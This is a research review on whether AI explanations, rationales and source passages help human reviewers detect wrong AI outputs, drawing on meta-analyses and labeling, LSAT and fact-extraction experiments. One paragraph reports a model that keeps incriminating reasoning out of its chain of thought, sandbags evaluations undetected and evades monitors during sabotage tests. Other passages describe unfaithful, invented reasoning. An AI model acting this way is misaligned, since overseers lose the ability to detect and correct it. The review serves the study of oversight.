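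Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier experiments to show how much this depends on the task. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no explanation raised accuracy by more than 1 point. People were poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, which left more room for an explanation to help. But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by 7 points. Random words contain no clue about which reviews are fake, so much of the 10-point improvement probably had another cause.

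Fok and Weld use a different standard and list the same hotel experiment as a failure, because the team did not outperform both the person and the system. A person can come closer to a good system's accuracy by agreeing with it more often. Guo and colleagues count that as an improvement, but it would lower a reviewer's detection rate. For spot-checking, the theory seems right about when to accept an output but too strict about when to doubt one. A misread question or a poor track record can justify a closer look, but neither justifies marking an item correct.

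### Verifiability and faithfulness

Whether a rationale lets a reader check an output doesn't depend on whether it is faithful to what led the model to that output. A model might say from memory that 10,403 is not prime and find the factors only afterwards. The rationale "101 × 103 = 10,403" would then be unfaithful, but it would still prove that 10,403 is not prime.

An explanation can also be faithful without helping a reviewer verify the output. A simple risk model may score a defendant by adding up points for age, previous arrests and employment. A printout of those points is faithful, since they produced the score, but it doesn't show whether the defendant will be arrested again. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, though they allow that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

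*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answer. But unfaithfulness at the final step rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across datasets and models. An unfaithful final step might therefore help reviewers identify answers the model is uncertain about, though models can also be certain of wrong answers.

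Researchers often test faithfulness by changing the input. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a method in which researchers alter the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Other researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it.

Models often fail these tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options reduced accuracy by up to 36%, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the order. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the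 model invented plausible reasoning for an answer it had been given.

Those results come from older models and mostly from planted cues, but the problem also appears without such cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that frontier models sometimes answer yes both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?", with reasoning for each. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites more favorable findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Reasoning for a hard calculation may therefore be a more trustworthy record of how the model reached its answer than reasoning for a label it could assign at once.

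On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can detect misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

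These tests concern misconduct, which an ordinary wrong label doesn't involve. But they weaken the case for treating a displayed chain of reasoning as a reliable record of how the model worked. A reviewer can check a quotation against the complaint without such a record.

### A balanced measure of verifiability

Balanced verifiability, the measure from Zhu and colleagues, gives wrong and correct answers equal weight. It also separates the answers a rater can judge without help from those she cannot.

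The rater, who may be a person or a model, first sees a question and an answer without a justification and accepts or rejects the answer. This sorts the answers into four cells: correct and accepted, correct and rejected, wrong and rejected, wrong and accepted. A rater then judges the answers with their justifications. For each cell, the researchers calculate the share of answers judged rightly, and they average the four shares. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 20 of them wrong:

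| Answer | Verdict without justification | Number of answers | Judged rightly with justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| Correct | Rejected | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Wrong | Accepted | 12 | 3 | 25% |

The balanced verifiability is

$$\frac{1.00 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.25}{4} \approx 0.66.$$

The justifications raise the rater's overall accuracy from 78% to 86% but lower her error detection rate from 40% (8 of 20) to 35% (7 of 20). They mostly lead her to accept correct answers she had rejected, and they also lead her to accept half the errors she had caught.

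As with the simpler average of two rates, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5. A rater who ignores the justifications and repeats her first verdicts also scores 0.5, however skilled she is. A higher score should mean that the justifications correct more wrong verdicts than they cause, with each cell counted equally.

This reading is wrong if the second verdict is just a fresh attempt. The complaint reviewer, for example, detects 60% of wrong labels and accepts 95% of correct ones. If she judged every item twice, with no rationale and no memory of her first verdict, and her mistakes fell at random, she would score 0.775. Part of a high score can therefore reflect the rater's ability. Individual cell scores and comparisons that use the same raters are more informative than the average alone.

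### What the measure found

Zhu and colleagues first tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, ten from each cell. Every student judged some answers with a justification and others without, and never saw the same problem twice. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. With fewer than 150 judgments in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the justifications may have made no difference or even helped slightly. The students had also passed a test on checking AI-written solutions, and half the answers they saw were wrong, far more than a typical reviewer would see.

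GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are small models by current standards, supplied all the other ratings. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is closer to moderate agreement, though Zhu and colleagues call it high. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, an improvement the students did not show. For the main experiments, the researchers let the models reason when showing them only the answer, which brought them closer to the students.

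With these raters, Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through successive stages of training. One stage, preference training, teaches a model to produce responses that people prefer. It raised Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 65.9% to 82.2%. But of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, the share they caught when shown one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

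The published figures allow 16 such comparisons, covering two models, four benchmarks and the two wrong-answer cells. Preference training lowered the score in 14 of them. The average over all four cells still rose in six of the eight model-benchmark pairs, because raters accepted more of the correct answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent justifications make wrong answers look more convincing. Another possibility is that a better model solves the easy problems and leaves errors that are harder to spot.

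Larger models showed a similar loss. These are the results on GSM8K for Tulu and three much larger models, with the last two columns giving the share of wrong answers that raters detected once they had the justification:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Wrong, accepted at first | Wrong, rejected at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3.1 | 88.2% | 0.788 | 50.6% | 76.8% |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 7.1% | 50.0% |
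| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 22.3% | 42.9% |

DeepSeek-V3's justifications led the raters to accept nearly three quarters of the errors they had already caught. This result is based on few errors, because each benchmark had only 200 questions and the model got about 4% wrong. The raters were also weaker than the models they judged, so a stronger rater might be misled less often. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to the pattern on the competition problems, with 90.3% accuracy and the highest balanced verifiability of the seven models tested (0.833).

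Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the justifications without changing the answers. They had a model rewrite the justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or more briefly. On GSM8K, each kind of rewrite lowered the score for all three models tested, by 0.015 to 0.080. On other benchmarks the effects were mixed. Making the lowest-confidence justifications sound uncertain usually raised the score by less than 0.02. Hedging every justification worked about as well, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

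Adding information from outside the justification worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several alternatives and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083, mostly because raters caught more wrong answers. The same method gave no consistent gain on factual questions. For those, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model check each claim and insert a note beside any it found false or could not verify. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. Because the notes mark which claims to doubt, the gain depends on how accurate the fact-checking model is.

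### What a checkable rationale contains

A checkable rationale gives the reviewer a check whose result should depend on whether the output is right. The simplest form is a quotation with its location. If the rationale for the cancelled-plan complaint had quoted "You didn't charge me twice this month", the reviewer would have seen the word "didn't". A shorter quotation, "charge me twice", would be just as accurate but would hide the error, so she needs the location to read the surrounding words. The location also directs her back to the source. In an eye-tracking experiment on staff rosters, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check.

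When the output is a number, the rationale can give a calculation that the reviewer can rerun. Suppose an AI system reports that a company's revenue grew by 12% and shows the working as (448 − 400)/400. Rerunning the calculation checks the arithmetic, but not whether 400 was last year's revenue. The figure might come from the wrong year or from one division of the company, so the rationale also needs to give the location of each number in the source.

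In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) describe this problem in AI-produced research. They distinguish between the author's claim, the artefact a tool checks (such as a formal proof or a script), and the tool's verdict. A sound tool guarantees only that the verdict fits the artefact. If an AI system translates a theorem about odd numbers into a formal statement about prime numbers, the tool may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

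Eigner and colleagues recommend translating every artefact back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", and comparing it with the original claim, though they caution that the translation can also be wrong. They also change one assumption or number at a time and rerun the check. If the check still passes after a change that should matter, it never used the changed item.

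When there is nothing to calculate, the rationale can include a claim that the source could contradict. "The customer is unhappy about a charge" fits both "duplicate charge" and "charge after cancellation", so it gives the reviewer no reason to prefer either label. "The customer reports two charges for the same month" fits only "duplicate charge", and the complaint contradicts that claim. The original rationale, that the customer "describes being charged twice", was nearly this specific, and a careful reviewer could have refuted it in seconds.

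## Whether justifications help people catch wrong outputs

A careful reviewer could refute the rationale for the cancelled-plan complaint in seconds, but many reviewers are in a hurry. Many experiments have tested whether people decide better when an AI system explains its answer. Most measure people's overall accuracy, which combines catching wrong answers with accepting correct ones.

### The pooled results

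*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles, all with classification tasks and a control group. Haag looked for three kinds of explanation: the input features that mattered most to the model, small changes to the input that would have changed the answer, and similar examples. Written arguments were not a separate category, so the results are only indirect evidence about justifications.

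Haag measured effects as standardized mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores. People who saw the AI system's answer with an explanation did better than unaided people by 0.52, a medium-sized effect, across comparisons with 4,589 participants. They did better than people who saw the answer alone by only 0.09, across comparisons with 7,706 participants, so most of the improvement came from the answer. If scores follow a normal distribution, someone who saw both the answer and an explanation would beat an unaided person about 64% of the time and someone who saw only the answer about 53% of the time.

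Some of the remaining 0.09 may come from flaws in the experiments. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, researchers exclude participants after assigning them to groups or don't explain how they assigned them. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Four of the 33 experiments had a high risk, and without them the pooled effect is 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15). In the comparison with unaided people, the effect didn't rise with the risk of bias. It was 0.62 in the low-risk experiments and 0.37 in those with some concerns.

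The estimate has also stayed stable as the evidence has grown. An earlier version of the analysis, Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 14 papers and also found an effect of 0.09, with an interval that just included zero. In the 2026 version, removing five unusual results out of 68 barely changed the average but greatly reduced the variation between experiments. The three kinds of explanation had effects between −0.02 and 0.11, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

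*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applies a higher standard, comparing people working with AI systems against whichever was better alone, the person or the system. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, the combination did worse than the better of the two (effect size 0.23) but better than people alone (effect size 0.64). Neither explaining the system's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays.

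The evidence does not fully support that advice. Haag used experiments that compared people with and without explanations under otherwise similar conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues largely compared results across experiments that also differed in tasks, systems and participants. They suspect the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI system, but had too few experiments to check. None of the experiments can have used current language models.

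The relative skill of the person and the system did matter. When people alone were better than the system alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows both results using the same design. The system was 73% accurate in both tasks. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the system's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept all of the system's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system.

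The complaint reviewer judges fewer labels correctly than the model does, but her job is to find the model's mistakes.

### How accuracy can rise while detection falls

Let *p* again be the share of wrong outputs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of items that a reviewer judges correctly is

$$A = pd + (1-p)(1-f).$$

If a justification changes *d* by Δ*d* and *f* by Δ*f*, accuracy changes by

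$$\Delta A = p\,\Delta d - (1-p)\,\Delta f.$$

When errors are rare, *p* is small and the false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. If 2% of labels are wrong, lowering the false alarm rate by one percentage point offsets a 49-point drop in the detection rate.

Suppose fluent justifications make the complaint reviewer more trusting, so that her false alarm rate drops from 5% to 3% and her detection rate from 60% to 30%. Her accuracy rises from 94.3% to 95.7%, although she now catches half as many errors. Even if she caught none, her accuracy would be 95.1%, still higher than the original 94.3%.

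In a laboratory experiment where half the outputs are wrong, the same change in behavior would lower her accuracy from 77.5% to 63.5%. The two effects cancel out when about 6% of outputs are wrong. Whether a justification appears to help in an experiment can therefore depend on the share of wrong outputs the researchers chose.

A pooled effect near zero is also hard to interpret, because explanations may have changed nothing, or they may have made people accept more correct answers and miss more errors. Haag notes that his analysis covers only accuracy, not outcomes such as decision time or whether people's trust matches the system's reliability. Only experiments that report results for wrong outputs separately can show whether explanations help people detect errors.

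### Experiments on checking labels

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied a process close to the complaint review. A language model labels texts and explains each label, a second model scores how trustworthy the labels look, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. To find out what these people should see, the researchers showed some only the text, some the text and label, and some the text, label and explanation.

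The study used two tasks. In one, which used the SNLI dataset, people judged how the meanings of two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. In the other, they judged the stance a text takes on a topic. A summary by Megagon Labs, the lab behind the study, reports that people were most accurate on SNLI when they saw both the label and the explanation. On the stance task, the groups did not differ significantly.

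More assistance made people more accurate only when the model's label was correct. When the label was wrong, people who saw it were less accurate than people who saw only the text. Adding the explanation neither helped nor did further harm, even though the model wrote it to support the wrong label. The higher accuracy on SNLI is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people catch errors.

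Explanations did seem to help the second model, which identified wrong labels better than a method based on the first model's confidence. It used 73 features of the explanation, along with features of the text and the label. Like the classifier that Ahtisham and colleagues trained on rationales, it could use statistical patterns that a person reading one explanation might miss.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much suggested labels influence annotators when they come without explanations. Their 350 crowdworkers made 7,000 annotations. In the main task, the workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or unmet community needs. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

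GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked their basic understanding.

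GPT-4's suggestions greatly changed the labels workers chose. Without seeing them, the workers' majority vote matched 40% of the labels GPT-4 chose. With them, it matched 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. When the screen highlighted the suggested labels in advance, all five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 38% of its labels, compared with 8% without suggestions. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, went from four excerpts without suggestions to 19 with them. An analyst using the labels made with suggestions would draw a very different conclusion about what motivated the speakers.

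Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations. A company that shows reviewers the model's label first risks underestimating its error rate in the same way. If seeing the label halved the complaint reviewer's detection rate, the confirmed error rate in her sample would drop from 1.2% to 0.6% with no change in the model's labels.

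Workers were sometimes right to adopt a suggestion. The task was subjective, and even unaided workers often disagreed. A suggestion may also draw attention to a fitting label that someone choosing among 20 would overlook. Schroeder and colleagues therefore measured how much suggestions influence people, not how often people miss errors. But the influence was large enough that an explanation would have to counter a strong tendency to agree.

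### The law-school admission questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit in an experiment with 80 university students with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students were given ten difficult questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. The researchers chose questions that ChatGPT-5 had already answered, six correctly and four incorrectly.

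The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to each of four groups. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answer. The second saw the answer and the model's explanation, the third saw the answer and an explanation drawn from earlier research and based on a commercial preparation guide, and the fourth saw the answer and the model's stated probability for each answer choice.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
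|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery means the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. It is a stricter measure than the detection rate, which also counts students who noticed a problem but chose another wrong answer.

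The model's explanations improved both rates. Students who saw them accepted 107 of 120 correct answers, compared with 75 for students who didn't, and recovered from 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22. They were also the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. Greater trust alone would have raised agreement but lowered recovery, so this is good evidence that written justifications can help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

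The size of the improvement is less certain. All 80 judgments in each group concern the same four wrong answers, so one unusually revealing explanation could account for much of the difference. If the judgments were independent, the 20-point gain in recovery would be 2.7 times its standard error, but judgments of the same question or by the same student are likely to be related. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in recovery across the four groups, but they give the same test statistic for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. They don't report a test comparing recovery between any two groups.

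An explanation also had plenty of room to help. Students who saw only the AI's wrong answer recovered 27.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four choices. Even with an explanation, students failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the students would have avoided more of these errors without AI.

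In a separate experiment, 100 students worked on RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The AI was again wrong on four of ten puzzles. Unaided students solved 24.6%, and students who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Explanations, heatmaps and probabilities did not significantly improve results further.

Students who read explanations of the puzzle answers recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group with AI support. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. This gap is only suggestive, because the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance and the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group. But it illustrates how overall accuracy can hide differences in how often people catch wrong answers. By the published rates, the two groups'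 overall accuracy was close, at 57.0% and 60.5%. If only 10% of the AI's answers had been wrong and the rates had stayed the same, the group with explanations would have been more accurate, at 77% against 72%.

In another puzzle experiment, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation or heatmap. Their confidence increased only at this last stage. In the cases analyzed where the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

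The staged design is also relevant to the advice to choose a label before looking at the model's. When the AI's answer differed from a student's first choice, students with the lowest confidence in that choice switched to the AI's answer in 82% of cases, compared with 36% for those with the highest confidence. Choosing first seems to protect reviewers much less when they are unsure of their choice.

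### Why the results differ

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations may have suited the LSAT questions better than the visual puzzles. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a written explanation can refer directly to its steps, whereas the reader has to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions. Haag gives a similar reason for the mixed results in his analysis, drawing on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. His finding that no type of explanation was reliably better than another is compatible with this, but he didn't measure how well the explanations fitted their tasks.

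The two sets of experiments by Cohen and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because they differed in more than the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than ChatGPT-5, wrote the explanations of the puzzles, and these may have been worse. It had trouble counting the elements in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its instructions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of any single factor.

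The difference between words and pictures can't be the whole answer, because the tasks Wang and colleagues used were also verbal. A more promising answer is that the explanations covered different things. For the LSAT questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four choices, including those it did not choose. When the AI was wrong, a student could therefore compare the case for its answer with what it had written about the correct one. For the cancelled-plan complaint, the same instruction would produce a sentence about "charge after cancellation", which would probably mention the plan cancelled in March. No experiment here compared explanations of every choice with explanations of the chosen answer alone, so this is a guess.

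The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues tested more directly whether the reader can follow and check the argument, and overreliance depended on difficulty. By contrast, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had no means of verifying the solution. Displayed reasoning and explanations written afterwards both made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants gave most weight to the underlying evidence, whether or not they also saw an explanation, but they found explanations useful as signs of where the system might be unreliable.

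Having all the necessary information on the page isn't enough, however. Visual puzzles, LSAT questions and competition mathematics problems all contain everything needed to solve them, but the students in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues judged the mathematics problems about equally well with and without justifications. A justification has to make checking easier than solving the problem from scratch, so the reader must be able to compare its claims with the problem quickly.

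Explanations have also had less favorable results on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues list among several in which explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the expert explanations led to 29 recoveries out of 80, seven more than the AI's answer alone and nine fewer than the model's explanations. Something about the explanations themselves probably contributed to the large improvement, not only the kind of question.

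Part of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing explanations with different things. Haag's two averages, 0.52 and 0.09, show how much the comparison matters. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, when the model was wrong, people who saw its label and explanation did worse than unaided people, but no differently from people who saw only the label. Had the researchers compared them only with the unaided group, they might have blamed the explanation for harm that the label caused. The LSAT experiment had no unaided group, so it shows that explanations improved on a bare answer, but not whether students would have done better without either.

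None of these experiments tested whether the share of wrong outputs changes the effect of a justification. Cohen and colleagues kept it at 40% in both the LSAT experiment and the larger puzzle experiment. Haag couldn't include the AI system's accuracy in his analysis of what makes explanations work, because the experiments either didn't report it or were too similar. If the LSAT rates carried over to 300 complaint labels, six of them wrong, the model's explanations would raise recovered errors from 1.7 to 2.9 and cut the correct labels that the reviewer rejects from 110 to 32. Most of the benefit would be fewer false alarms. But a reviewer who meets one wrong label in fifty, rather than the students' four wrong answers in ten, may read the explanations much less critically.

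## Source passages, two-sided arguments and critiques

If an output is wrong, its justification supports a wrong answer. Source passages, two-sided rationales and critiques should make errors easier to notice, but they can also lead the reviewer to reject correct outputs.

### Passages without a verdict

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared source passages with explanations in a task much like a spot-check of extracted facts. They chose three articles about research on threatened animals and had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, extract five facts from each, such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding. All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers had the model write a plausible but wrong version of each. For a study of grouse in Scotland, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada. They asked 162 American crowdworkers to judge 15 answers each. On average,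 30% of those answers were wrong.

One group of 54 could open and search the full article. Another saw only three paragraphs from it, and the third saw only an explanation written by the same model. The researchers picked the paragraphs with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The query was the name of the field plus the AI's answer. If the answer is "Alberta, Canada" and the article never mentions Alberta, the search returns paragraphs that match on other words. A reader who sees Scotland in them, or no mention of Alberta, has good reason to reject the answer.

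| Shown with the answer | Seconds per judgment | Accuracy | Acceptance rate | Detection rate (approximate) | False alarm rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, the accuracy is *A* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), as before, and the acceptance rate is *R* = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Subtracting the second from the first removes the false alarm rate and leaves

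$$A - R = p(2d - 1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - R}{2p}.$$

For the explanation group, that is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or about 41%. The results are approximate because 30% is an average and the researchers excluded some responses.

The groups' overall accuracy differed so little that chance could explain it, but people who saw explanations missed about six in ten errors, compared with two in ten for people who saw passages. Irons and colleagues found that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups.

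Compared with the full article, passages saved over a quarter of the time without making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The passage group caught somewhat more errors than the full-article group but also rejected more correct answers. The mean of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted was 82% for both groups, compared with 69% for the explanation group.

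Explanations saved even more time, so a reviewer with an hour to spend could open more items. At the speeds in the table, she would judge about 79 answers with the article, 109 with passages and 142 with explanations. With 30% of answers wrong, she would catch about 17, 26 and 17 errors. The extra speed of explanations roughly makes up for the errors she misses, compared with reading the article, but passages do much better than either. (The researchers timed only correct judgments, so the real numbers may differ.)

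Speed makes up for less when reviewers are judging a whole batch. If they check 300 items and find no errors, the upper bound on the batch's error rate is about 1.2% when they work from source passages and 2.5% when they work from explanations.

If these rates carried over to the complaint labels, of which 2% are wrong, the choice between passages and explanations would look quite different on paper. Here is what a reviewer would do, on average, with a random sample of 300:

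| Shown with the label | Errors caught (of 6) | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 4.4 | 27 | 91% |
| Passages | 4.8 | 47 | 84% |
| Explanation | 2.4 | 6 | 97% |

A company that measured only accuracy would choose explanations, and its reviewer would catch half as many errors as with passages. With passages, though, somebody has to confirm about 51 flags to find fewer than five errors, whereas explanations produce only eight flags to confirm.

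The experiment may not give a fair picture of explanations, because the researchers described the task differently to the model and to the workers. They prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but told the workers that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Workers who believed this had some reason to accept an answer that the second AI endorsed, and an honest description might have made them more careful. On the other hand, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was incorrect instead of defending it, and the researchers kept those explanations. Without them, the workers would probably have caught even fewer errors.

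The workers had little sense of the difference. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 4.1 with the article and 4.2 with either passages or explanations. The explanation group rated its material the most useful. Its members also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3), although all three groups trusted their supporting information about equally. A company that chose a display by asking reviewers which they preferred might well pick the one that led them to miss the most errors.

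### Where passages fail

A three-paragraph excerpt can leave out what a reviewer needs to check an answer. Irons and colleagues separated short answers, such as a location, from answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats. For short answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. For combined answers, reviewers with the full article judged significantly better than those with explanations, and somewhat better than those with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. The passage group also rejected more of the combined answers. The researchers suggest that people prefer to reject an answer they can't confirm from the excerpt, which would explain many of the false alarms.

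A passage can also support an answer that the rest of the document contradicts. Suppose an AI system reports that a contract has a notice period of 30 days. A search for "notice period 30 days" finds clause 12, which gives that figure. An amendment on page 38 reads "the term in clause 12 shall be three months". It shares few words with the query, so it may not appear in the top three results. If it doesn't, the reviewer reads an accurate quotation from the right contract and accepts a wrong answer. A search built from the AI's answer tends to find text that resembles the answer, so a better system would also search with the question alone.

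The experiment probably contained few errors of this kind, because the model generated the wrong answers on request and many of them, like Alberta, had no basis in the article. Errors that a model makes on its own often come from misreading a real passage. A hurried reviewer who sees that passage may misread it in the same way, as could happen with the cancelled-plan complaint.

### Links that few people open

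Passages help only if the reviewer reads them. Irons and colleagues kept an article only if the worker had opened the passages or explanations for at least four of the five answers, so their results describe people who looked at the material. Many systems give reviewers only a link, which they may choose not to open.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded how often people do. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong answer had detected the error.

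| Shown with the answer | Accepted when correct | Rejected when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, whereas sources alone helped them accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the gain in detecting wrong answers. Detection rates were low partly because the researchers chose hard questions. They tried out 32 and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one.

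People opened at least one source in only 318 of the 1,232 cases where they could, or about 26%, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. They took about twice as long on questions where they opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source rejected it only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who opened sources may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

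In an earlier, smaller part of the study, sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from square to square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant at first accepted its answer, but noticed the mistake after looking at the sources and corrected it. In all, participants got the right answer despite a ChatGPT error 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. Four other times, they checked sources and still accepted the wrong answer. Some links were broken or irrelevant.

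When a reviewer gets a link to a whole web page, she has to find the relevant sentence herself. Workers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues also had to click a button, but the text then appeared beside the answer, already narrowed down to three paragraphs. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare their detection rates directly. Still, reviewers seem more likely to read a passage on the screen than one behind a link, and Kim and colleagues give no reason to think that reviewers in a hurry will click.

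### Explanations that contradict themselves

Some errors are visible in the explanation itself. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, the model answered yes but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share slightly under half.

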